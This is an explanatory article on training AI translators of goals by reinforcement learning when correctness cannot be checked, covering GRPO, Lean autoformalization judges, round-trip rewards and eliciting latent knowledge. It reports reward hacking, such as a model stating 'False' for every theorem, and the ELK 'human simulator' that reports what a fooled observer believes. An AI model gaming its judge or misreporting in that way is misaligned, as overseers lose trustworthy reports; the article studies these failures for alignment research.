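# Training a reinforcement learner to translate goals when the correct translation cannot be checked

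## What it means to translate a goal, and why the reward needs a verifier

Translating a goal means restating it in a form that another system can use, without changing its meaning. A person may have a goal in plain English and need it as a formula for a proof checker, a sentence in a language they cannot read, or the internal terms a neural network uses to represent the world. The original form is the source, and the form it must be translated into is the target. A translator can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This model is the forward translator, because it turns source into target. Such training needs a verifier, which is any procedure for deciding whether a translation is correct, and for many goals nobody has one.

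John Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation* (2020) treats translation as the central problem of AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Wentworth begins with a limiting case in which computing power and data are so cheap that software can model the physical world down to its molecules and answer any query about it. People would still need a way to specify what they want, which involves things like trees, cats and other people. But a model can predict well from molecules alone, without a concept such as "tree", so a person or program has to translate the human concept into the model's terms. One reader objected that an AI system would probably learn concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth replied that this helps only as far as the system's concepts resemble human ones, which nobody should take for granted.

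The essay compares ways of translating a goal to ways of translating English into Korean. Writing a program by hand is like translating by hand. Using a better programming language would be like translating with a dictionary, but anyone who had that dictionary would already be most of the way to automatic translation. Training on examples is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who haven't been told in Korean that this is a language lesson.

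In reinforcement learning, there are no instructions. The Korean speakers try things, and someone pays them whenever they happen to translate English into Korean. But the person paying has to know which attempts were correct, and Wentworth thinks that is no easier than specifying the goal: "Rather than translating English-to-Korean, we're translating English-to-incentives."

Checking an answer can be far easier than producing one. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a book on the practice of reinforcement learning, relies on this, since a maths answer can be compared with the known result and a code patch can be run against its tests. Wentworth allows that paying for translations might similarly be easier than writing specifications, and suggests two schemes. One group could translate into Korean and another back into English, with both rewarded if the result matches the original. Or someone could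 give the Korean text to another Korean speaker and see what that person does. Wentworth had seen no compelling evidence that such schemes work, and expected them to run into the same odd corner cases and long tail of difficult translations as every other approach.

Wentworth expects that AI systems will eventually do the translating, but sees a chicken-and-egg problem. A system that hasn't learned English cannot act on the request "please learn this language" until someone has put that request into terms the system can use. People have to do this first translation themselves, and a mistake in it spoils everything that follows. In the comments, Wentworth and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether trial and error could supply the missing check. The first translation looks less difficult now than it did in 2020, since language models trained on human text respond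 to a request for a translation much as a person would. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the observation that people and neural networks seem to converge on many of the same concepts. But a model that interprets the request correctly may still translate badly, and someone then has to notice the mistake.

### A fluent model and no bilingual speaker

A few months after Wentworth's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case that isolates the problem of checking a translation, in *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020). A language model is trained on large amounts of English and Klingon, an alien language, until it is fluent in both, but none of the texts are matched and no one speaks both languages. The model has presumably learned enough to express a Klingon thought in English, but it is not clear how anyone could train it to do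 so. Christiano wants an objective that rewards the model's best attempt, even when there is no neat equivalent. For an awkward word, the model could explain that it names a small animal, familiar to most Klingons and probably something like a frog, and say how unsure it is of that guess.

Human feedback does not provide a verifier. A person who doesn't know Klingon has no grounds for preferring one English explanation of a Klingon sentence over another. Debate, a method in which two models argue against each other before a human judge, does little better. Suppose one debater holds that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". Each phrase provides only a little evidence, and to use it the debaters must first agree on what the rest of the phrase means. A model may also be unable to produce its evidence at all, just as a person who speaks Spanish and English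 can translate a word without recalling how they learned its meaning. Hiring better-informed judges would only postpone the problem, because Christiano expects future models to generate knowledge that no human has.

Christiano's tentative proposal adds a helper model that explains the meaning of phrases to a person. While the main model trains on Klingon text, a person repeatedly uses the helper's explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon passage, and the helper is trained to improve these guesses. A person then uses the same helper to evaluate proposed translations from Klingon into English, and those evaluations become the reward for a translator. The proposal is attractive because anyone can check the next word of a real text.

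Christiano, who labels the scheme a "vague hope", says its weakness is the prior over helpers, the rule for preferring some helpers to others before seeing evidence. With the wrong prior, the helper could be a second copy of the Klingon model, which would give the person good predictions but no understanding. One commenter gave the example of a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". A helper could give the person that word, or it could invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the person would predict the word correctly without learning what the text means. A reply in the same discussion suggests that a crude prior might be enough for translation, such as one that favours helpers which mostly explain what terms mean.

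*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has since reported that training without any human labels can match or exceed training with human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. This only partly answers Christiano, because the two can be compared only on tasks that humans can supervise, which excludes translating Klingon.

### Three kinds of target

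The difficulty takes a different shape depending on what the target is. Three kinds of target matter in what follows:

- A formal specification: "every alarm must bring a guard" becomes a logical formula that a program can parse.
- A natural language the judge cannot read: an English instruction becomes a Klingon sentence.
- A model's internal representation: "keep the diamond in the vault" becomes a condition on the variables with which a network tracks what lies at each point in space.

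If the translation is a formal specification, the judge can usually read both the English goal and the formula, at least in principle. The formula has an exact meaning, but it is uncertain whether the English speaker meant the same thing.

A translation can be correct or incorrect even when nobody can read the source language. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) defines correctness by imagining a mermaid fluent in both English and the communication of sperm whales. A translator's error rate is the probability that its output differs from the mermaid's. Nobody can measure that rate, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove bounds on it for a method that picks the translator whose outputs look most plausible as English. In one of their models, a language consists of facts of the form "sharks eat salmon",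 and the bound has two terms. The first shrinks as more source text comes in. The second is of the order of log *n* / (α²*d*), where *n* is the number of things the target language can name, *d* measures how many facts connect each thing to others, and α is the degree to which the two languages agree on those facts. More text doesn't reduce the second term, because two different mappings can fit everything anyone has heard. Richer languages have less of this ambiguity. The models are deliberately simple, and the proofs assume that a correct translator is among the candidates.

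Plausibility can also mislead, because a false translation may read fluently. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) identifies this as a key challenge. Its test translates a conversation turn by turn and measures how often the results make more sense in their original order than shuffled. On human languages with little data, where reference translations (translations known to be correct) exist, the test's scores correlated highly with a standard comparison against those references. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) shows a smaller case of the same problem in English translations of a code of short symbol strings that AI agents had developed among themselves. The translations captured several of the concepts in a message but sometimes added irrelevant details.

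The standard example for internal representations comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may instead have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. To translate this correctly into English, a model has to search the positions for the diamond and report which human category its location falls under. The paper calls a model that does this the direct translator. Another model, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. As long as people can tell what happened, the two models give the same answers and earn the same training score. Their answers differ when somebody tampers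 with the camera in a way that people can't detect.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this worry in theorems. It starts from the premise that feedback cannot depend directly on facts the developers do not observe. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under that feedback simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome. It also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that inspect the network itself. The paper assumes that developers and agent divide the world into the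 same variables, so its result holds even without mismatched concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell's paper addresses that mismatch by considering two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different internal variables. It examines when one agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the other's. Given a few background assumptions, two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The variable must account for all the statistical dependence between separate parts of the observations, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since it can be determined from any chunk of the gas and, once it is known, the states of distant chunks are independent. It is much less clear that a concept such as fairness meets them. Even where the conditions hold, they guarantee only that a correct translation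 exists and don't provide a test for whether a given output is that translation.

### How the reward shapes the translator

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule a model uses to choose its output. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible output *y* given an input *x*. The reward is a number assigned to each output, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase the expected reward. If a reference translation is available, the reward can be 1 for an output equivalent to the reference and 0 for any other output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses the case where exact references are missing or insufficient, and the designer has to build the reward from the input and the candidate output alone. This is usually the case when translating goals.

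The training method in most of the experiments to come is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the update can depend on whether an output did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with one another. Each output receives an advantage:

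advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose the forward translator produces four formulas for the source "every alarm must bring a guard", which here means that a guard must come each time, but not necessarily the same one. The table shows each formula's advantage under a perfect verifier and under one that only checks whether the formula is well formed.

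| Output | Perfect verifier: reward | Advantage | Well-formedness test: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each alarm there is a guard who comes (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| There is one guard who comes to every alarm (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Formula with a missing bracket | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Formula with an undefined symbol | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Under the perfect verifier, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, and only the correct formula has a positive advantage. Under the weaker test, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the formula about a single tireless guard has the same advantage as the correct one. After more training, all four outputs will probably be well formed. Every reward will then be 1 and every advantage 0, so the model will stop learning from this input, whichever of the two readings it favors by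 then.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes both points in general terms: GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and a group provides no gradient when all its outputs earn the same reward.

GRPO as first published also includes a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and weighted the penalty by 0.04. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and training has raised it to 0.8, the estimator in *DeepSeekMath* gives a penalty of about 1.2 for that word, or 0.05 after weighting, which is small beside an advantage of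 1. Many current recipes omit the penalty; *AgentMath* (2025), for example, drops it to encourage exploration. For a translator, the penalty discourages strange uses of words, since these are improbable under the reference model, but it does not help distinguish a right translation from a wrong one that is worded just as naturally.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

The well-formedness test is a necessary check, meaning that every correct translation passes it, so a failure proves that the translation is wrong. A check is sufficient if everything that passes it is correct, and a perfect verifier is both necessary and sufficient. Exact match with a reference translation is sufficient but not necessary, because it rejects correct translations that are worded differently. This happens even in mathematics, where the range of valid wordings is narrow. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of answer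 checkers in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

When no reference exists, the checks that are easy to run nearly always test only necessary conditions, which a correct answer must meet but an incorrect one can meet too. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used tasks whose true answers they knew to measure how strongly passing such a check indicates a correct answer. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any reinforcement learning.

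| Task and check | Passed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests programs, public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO programs, public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, format and domain rules | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench maths, the model searches for its own errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Rejections were far more reliable. Those from the tests and the puzzle rules were right by construction, and those from the model's search for its own errors were right 95.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training method so that the model learns only from rejections. The new method makes rejected outputs less likely, gives accepted ones no direct reward, and skips any group in which every output failed. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 46.9% before training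 to 52.9%. Ordinary GRPO with the same flawed checks reached 48.9%, so the model improved somewhat even when training treated every pass as proof of correctness.

False passes do more harm when the model can learn to produce them. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study they cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Errors that follow a pattern the model can learn are much worse. When experimenters made a checker for arithmetic tasks accept wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic about rewards that come from an AI judge with a list of criteria. It evaluates a cheap judge by its agreement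 with a better judge, and acknowledges that such agreement does not establish correctness.

Mistranslations tend to follow patterns. A model that has replaced "each alarm has a guard" with "one guard has every alarm" can make the same swap in thousands of other sentences, and a check that misses it once will miss it every time. A stronger checker on the target side doesn't help. Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit of five benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's survey found vacuous statements, which a model can prove without solving anything, and statements that no one could prove.

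## Scoring with a syntax check and a judge that reads both sides

The most direct substitute for a reference translation is a judge that can read both the source and the target. Lean suits this approach because a mathematician or a language model can compare an English theorem with its Lean version. Researchers call automatic translation from English into Lean autoformalization. The translator writes only the theorem's statement and leaves a placeholder for the proof.

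### A reward from two checks

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds its reward from two checks. The Lean compiler first tests whether the output is a valid statement. A language model then checks whether the English problem and the Lean statement, with comments removed, have exactly the same conditions and conclusions. The reward is 1 if the output passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO with four outputs per problem and no KL penalty.

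The method needs no reference translations and was trained on 859 English statements from two benchmarks, miniF2F (school and competition maths) and ProofNet (undergraduate maths). Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, passed both checks on 4.0% of ProofNet problems before training and 26.2% after. Supervised training on 25,200 translated pairs brought the same model to only 18.9%. On textbook problems not used in training, the rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, compared with 7.5% after supervised training. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, almost never produced an acceptable statement at first, so it had little reward to learn from and had to be trained on 1,000 translated pairs first.

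Both checks were necessary. When Huang and colleagues trained the model without the judge, it soon gave the same simple statement for every problem. One theorem was named "realPartConstantImpliesConstant" but stated only "False". All of this model's outputs compiled, but the judge accepted none of them. When they removed the compiler instead, the model copied English from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.7% of these outputs, but only 0.3% compiled and none passed both checks.

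A model trained with both checks can still lose part of the meaning. One problem asks for a proof that a differentiable complex function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. Huang and colleagues print a sample translation that replaces the condition with "wherever the function takes the same value at two points, so does its imaginary part", which is true of every function. They do not report whether the judge accepted this sample.

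To check for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples by hand from each of two translators. Among the FormaRL model's compiling statements, the judge accepted 50.4% and people accepted 38.8%. For an earlier translator trained on examples, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so they saw no evidence of reward hacking. However, the judge in this comparison was a smaller model than the one that supplied most of the training rewards, so the results are weak evidence about whether the translator had learned to exploit the particular mistakes of its training judge.

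### Training the judge

If the reward depends on a judge, one option is to train a better judge. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 Lean translations, half of them wrong, with verdicts from human experts. They trained judges on these by GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when the judge's verdict matched the expert's and followed the required format. The judge's verdicts can therefore be checked during training, but this requires expert labels.

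On a test with 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations, the open model Qwen3-32B accepted 24.8% of the incorrect ones before this training and 14.4% after. However, the share of correct translations it rejected rose from 4.0% to 11.6%. Peng and colleagues then used a trained judge as a filter, having a translator retry until its output passed. In a human check of 50 problems, 38% of the translator's first attempts were correct. Retrying until the output compiled raised this to 54%, and retrying until the judge also approved raised it to 84%.

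### Training the translator to criticize itself

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moves some of the judging into the translator. The model writes a Lean statement, criticizes it, and revises it within a single output until it finds nothing wrong. One problem asks which value of *x* minimizes *x*² − 14*x* + 3, and for a proof that it is 7. The model's first draft stated that the expression is at least as small at 7 as anywhere else. Its critique was that this did not identify 7 as the minimizer, so its second draft added that no other value attains the minimum. The objection is debatable, since the first draft already made 7 a minimizer, but the revision does rule out others.

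The final statement earns 1 if it compiles and CriticLean-14B, one of the judges from Peng and colleagues' project, finds it consistent with the problem. Each critique earns 1 if a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, agrees with its diagnosis of the draft. Without this second reward, critiques might decay into empty approval. The model receives credit for each round according to

*G*ₜ = clip(*r*ₜ + γ*G*ₜ₊₁, 0, 1)

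where *r*ₜ is the reward for that round's critique, *G*ₜ₊₁ is the credit for the next step, γ is a discount of at most 1, and "clip" cuts the result to the range from 0 to 1. The last step is the final statement, whose credit is simply its own reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the model writes two drafts. In its first critique the model reports a fault that isn't there, but its second critique is accurate and the final statement is correct. The final statement gets 1. The second round would get 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is clipped to 1, and the first gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Without clipping, the first round would get 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 despite its bad critique, because the later rewards add up. A round with an accurate critique gets full credit whatever happens next. That credit also applies to the draft, so a bad draft isn't penalized if the model describes its faults correctly.

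Chen and colleagues first trained the model on about 447,500 examples of drafting and criticizing, then ran reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 72.7% on four benchmarks, against 50.1% for the best earlier model of its size. The 8-billion version averaged 64.3%, against 49.5%. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, and AIME2025, which has only 30 problems, accounts for 10 of the larger model's 22.6 points of improvement.

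The next table shows the smaller model's performance on ProofNet and on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. All versions used the same training data.

| Version of the 8-billion model | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Translates in one pass, no critiques | 59.1% | 40.8% |
| Critiques and revises, warm start only | 62.3% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without clipping | 59.6% | 48.9% |
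| Reinforcement learning without critique rewards | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| Full method | 65.6% | 57.3% |

On PutnamBench, about half of the gain over one-pass translation came from the warm start. Rewarding the critiques helped on PutnamBench but made no difference on ProofNet. Reinforcement learning without clipping gave worse results than no reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-235B-A22B produced these scores and had also graded the critiques during training, so Chen and colleagues asked people to check the smaller model's outputs. The human checkers judged 86.1% correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to Qwen3-235B-A22B's 87.7% and 65.6%. Similar totals can hide errors in both directions, but they are evidence that the translator had not learned to fool its judge on a large scale.

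### How often judges err

Chen and colleagues also had experts label 859 formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. The most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts on 85.8% of them. CriticLean-14B, the source of ReForm's main training reward, agreed on 79.1%, and about a fifth of the statements it accepted were wrong. The experts also found errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements from miniF2F and 38.5% of those from ProofNet, including one that had 11 where the original had √11. Given these errors, FormaRL's main training judge may have been right to reject some of ProofNet's reference translations. It rejected 23% of them, and Huang and colleagues counted those rejections as mistakes.

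Newer judges still accept wrong statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) found that 14.8% of the ProofNet statements GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, as were 21.4% of those Claude Opus 4.6 accepted. On a harder set about special functions, which included deliberately altered statements, the figures were 15.7% and 31.0%. Judging 16 statements in one request, which would reduce the number of requests needed to compute a training reward, raised GPT-5.5's rate on that set to 22.2%.

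Mei and Douglas then added other tests to GPT-5.5's verdict. One evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. Another has a second model translate the Lean back into English, an idea that *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) turns into a training reward. With all the tests, the error rate among accepted statements fell to 4.8% on special functions and 9.2% on ProofNet, but the share of correct special-function statements that failed rose from 17.6% to 45.1%. This may be a good trade for a training reward, since a translator can learn to exploit false passes.

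In reinforcement learning, the translator tries each problem repeatedly, so the judge has many chances to accept a wrong translation. The smaller judge in FormaRL rejected 79.7% of deliberately falsified ProofNet statements. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 16% chance of rejecting eight wrong attempts in a row.

False rejections become a bigger problem as the translator improves. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements that compiled, but a review by Opus 5.5 and another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified only four of them as translation errors. Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, but there is also evidence from Lean, which proved nine pairs of statements equivalent where GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other.

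The judge's error rate explains much of this. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct translations and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 30% of the translator's outputs that compile are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, just 8% of the rejections are justified. At that stage, most of the zero rewards in training go to correct translations, and the translator learns to avoid whatever wording the judge tends to reject.

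Difficult material has a similar effect on a weaker judge. The language-model judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) was right about 84.5% of statements overall. On 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as unfaithful, but only 40 of those were unfaithful.

### A statement that loses a condition

Compiling is poor evidence that a translation is faithful, even when a capable model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 use the compiler's error messages to repair its statements. This raised the share that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed a test of meaning. To pass, a statement needed a score of at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An expert audited accepted statements and confirmed that 95.7% were faithful.

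One of the failures came from a simple textbook fact about matrices. If a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices is closed under products and inverses, then it contains the identity matrix. This is because, for any matrix *A* in *G*, its inverse is also in *G*, and so is their product, which is the identity.

The Lean translation has these conditions:

- If *A* and *B* are in *G*, then *AB* is in *G*.
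- If *A* is in *G*, then *A*⁻¹ is in *G*.

Its conclusion is that the identity is in *G*. The translation is false, though it looks like a faithful copy, because it omits the textbook's unstated assumption that every matrix in *G* is invertible. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. If *G* contains only the zero matrix, that matrix's product with itself and its "inverse" are both zero, so *G* meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

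The compiler accepted the statement. Gemini gave it 10 out of 10, so it would have received the full reward if Gemini had been the only judge. GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the statement failed because the test requires both judges to approve. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. An attempt to disprove the statement would also have exposed the error, because the counterexample is so small.

Other losses need a different check. Mei and Douglas describe a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, whose back-translation a judge had approved. The statement's conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. Mei and Douglas's remedy is to replace the conclusion with an arbitrary one and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion. This check would not catch the matrix error, because many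 sets of matrices meet the conditions in that statement.

### When the judge cannot find out

In all these examples, a careful expert could eventually find the mistake. In Christiano and colleagues' example of the guarded diamond, the judge sees only a video and may be unable to tell that the video is false. The table shows how a person's labels reward the direct translator, which reports the information in the predictor, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

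| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | "Safe": rewarded | "Safe": rewarded |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | "Stolen": rewarded | "Stolen": rewarded |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | "Stolen": not rewarded | "Safe": rewarded |

The first two cases leave the models tied, and the third favors the human simulator, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. The matrix statement is a small example of the tie. Gemini would presumably also accept a version that included the missing condition, so its reward doesn't favor including it.

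Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and, for each, look for any conceivable case in which it would fail. The first few try to obtain correct labels where an ordinary observer would be fooled. For example, a person could operate the vault, fake the video and then label what really happened. A model that simulates an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong. But a model could instead simulate a person who thinks of every trick humans could devise. It would pass this training and still miss a theft that relied on physics unknown to anyone.

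AI assistants might teach people that physics. But a model able to explain everything the vault's AI knows may take far more computing power to train than the vault's AI, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs little extra computing power. People could instead skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. Such a model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", and then people using it could not say where the diamond was.

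The other remedies keep the labels and add a penalty meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a whole model of human reasoning. | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of a person. |
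| Computing time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. | The training cases may be easy for a simulated person to work out. |
| Relying on late steps in the predictor's computation | The predictor works out the theft before it finishes the video. | If the thief fixes the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft. |
| Working with many different predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video. | A simulator can recognize its own predictor and answer nonsense with any other. |
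| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it, so similar cases get different answers. | A simulator can learn to tell a consistent false story. |

Most of these penalties require access to the model's internal computation, so a judge who reads only the source and the target could not apply them. The counterexamples also differ in strength. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about limiting computing time despite its counterexample, especially in combination with consistency checks, because carefully chosen training cases might make honest translation the fastest way to answer. Christiano estimated that there is perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

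## Scoring by translating back

A judge that compares a source with its translation has to understand the target, and nobody understands both English and Christiano's Klingon. Translating back removes that requirement. A second model, the back-translator, turns the translation back into the source form, and a rule or model called the comparer scores how well the result matches the original. This score is the round-trip reward. If "the dog is asleep" comes back as "the dog is dead", anyone who reads English can see that something went wrong, but not which model caused it.

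### The training loop

Wentworth's essay suggested paying two groups of human translators in this way. With GRPO, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a source sentence and sample several translations of it from the forward translator.
2. Translate each one back, without showing the back-translator the original.
3. Score each back-translation against the original.
4. Turn the scores into advantages by normalizing them within the group.
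5. Update the forward translator. Some versions update the back-translator too.

The loop needs only sentences in the source language. Suppose one of them is "The nurse gave the child two tablets", and the comparer measures word overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences.

| Translation | Back-translation | Overlap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
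| Correct | The nurse gave the child two tablets | 1.00 | +1.16 |
| Correct | The nurse gave two pills to the child | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| Wrong dose | The nurse gave the child ten tablets | 0.86 | +0.37 |
| Most of the meaning lost | The nurse is a child | 0.50 | −1.59 |

Training on this group would steer the model away from the worst translation. It would also encourage the translation with the wrong dose more than the second correct translation, because the dose is only one word in seven. Such cases matter more as the translator improves, because once every translation in a group is nearly right, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain.

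Anyone building such a loop has to choose a comparer and decide whether to train the back-translator as well. They can also reward the translation itself, for example for fluency.

### Dual learning

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, described the loop as a game between two agents who each know one language. The first sends a message through a translation model. The second cannot tell whether the translation is correct, never having seen the original, but can tell whether it is a natural sentence. The second agent then returns the message through another translation model, and the first compares it with what was sent. For an original *x* and a translation *y*, the reward is

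*r* = α · log *P*(*y*) + (1 − α) · log *P*(*x* | *y*)

The first probability comes from a language model for the target language and measures fluency. The second is the probability that the back-translator gives to the original sentence, so the comparer here is a likelihood. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, which gave fluency very little weight. They trained the forward translator by reinforcement learning and the back-translator by directly raising the probability of *x* given *y*.

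Both models had supervised training on examples, called a warm start, before reinforcement learning. One experiment used 12 million pairs of English and French sentences for this, and another used a tenth of them. The next table shows BLEU scores for the smaller warm start. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Supervised training only | With dual learning |
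|---|---|---|
| English to French, against references | 25.32 | 28.73 |
| French to English, against references | 22.27 | 27.50 |
| English to French to English, against the original | 28.28 | 48.94 |
| French to English to French, against the original | 32.63 | 50.38 |

Dual learning with a tenth of the pairs matched supervised training on all of them from French to English, where the supervised training scored 27.49. The round-trip scores rose by about 21 and 18 points, while translation quality rose by only about 3 and 5. Some gap is expected, because a round trip can return the original word for word, whereas a good translation rarely matches a reference exactly. But a builder who saw only the round-trip scores would have greatly overestimated the progress.

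One sample translation suggests where some of the extra points came from. Before dual learning, the model translated "The majority of the growth" as "La plus grande partie de la croissance", which came back as "Most of the growth". Afterwards it wrote "La majorité de la croissance", which came back as "The majority of growth". Both French phrases are correct, but the second is closer to the English wording. The same sentence mentions natural gas "schemes", which the model first translated as "systèmes" and later as "régimes", a French word for diets, governments and pension schemes. Both came back as "systems", so translating the word back did not favor the better choice, "systèmes".

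Dual learning soon became part of larger systems. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes one that combined it with a related method for sentences that have reference translations. *Dual Learning* (2020) compared it with a simpler use of back-translation, in which a model translates real target-language text into the source language and the forward translator trains on the resulting pairs. Dual learning scored 32.18 and 38.06 BLEU in the two directions between English and German, while the simpler method scored 30.43 and 37.17. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a later method combining two translators and two language models in one system did better still. Researchers have since applied round trips beyond human languages, including to the internal states of neural networks.

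### Six languages without parallel data

In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) combined the loop with GRPO. They started from two NLLB models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which can already translate between about 200 languages, many of them badly. Each model translated in both directions, producing four translations of each English sentence and four back-translations of each of those. They trained on 6,000 English sentences with the translations removed, so this stage used no parallel text, although NLLB had learned from parallel text earlier.

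They then compared the forward translations with held-out references. The scores below are in chrF++, which measures overlap in words and character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | 600M before | 600M after | 1.3B before | 1.3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 26.01 | 28.73 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 24.73 | 26.66 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 50.10 | 55.16 |
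| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 49.41 | 50.76 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 18.24 | 22.97 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 44.31 | 44.77 |

All twelve scores rose, by between 0.5 and 5.1 points. Since the references had no influence on the reward, this is good evidence that the translations improved. Part of the gain may come from adapting to the subjects and style of the dataset, which supplied both the training and test sentences.

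In all twelve cases, reinforcement learning also did better than ordinary supervised training on the same kind of round trip. Training on back-translated pairs, the simpler method from the 2020 comparison, won in five of the twelve, but it requires text in the target language, while Attia and Fikri's method needs only English.

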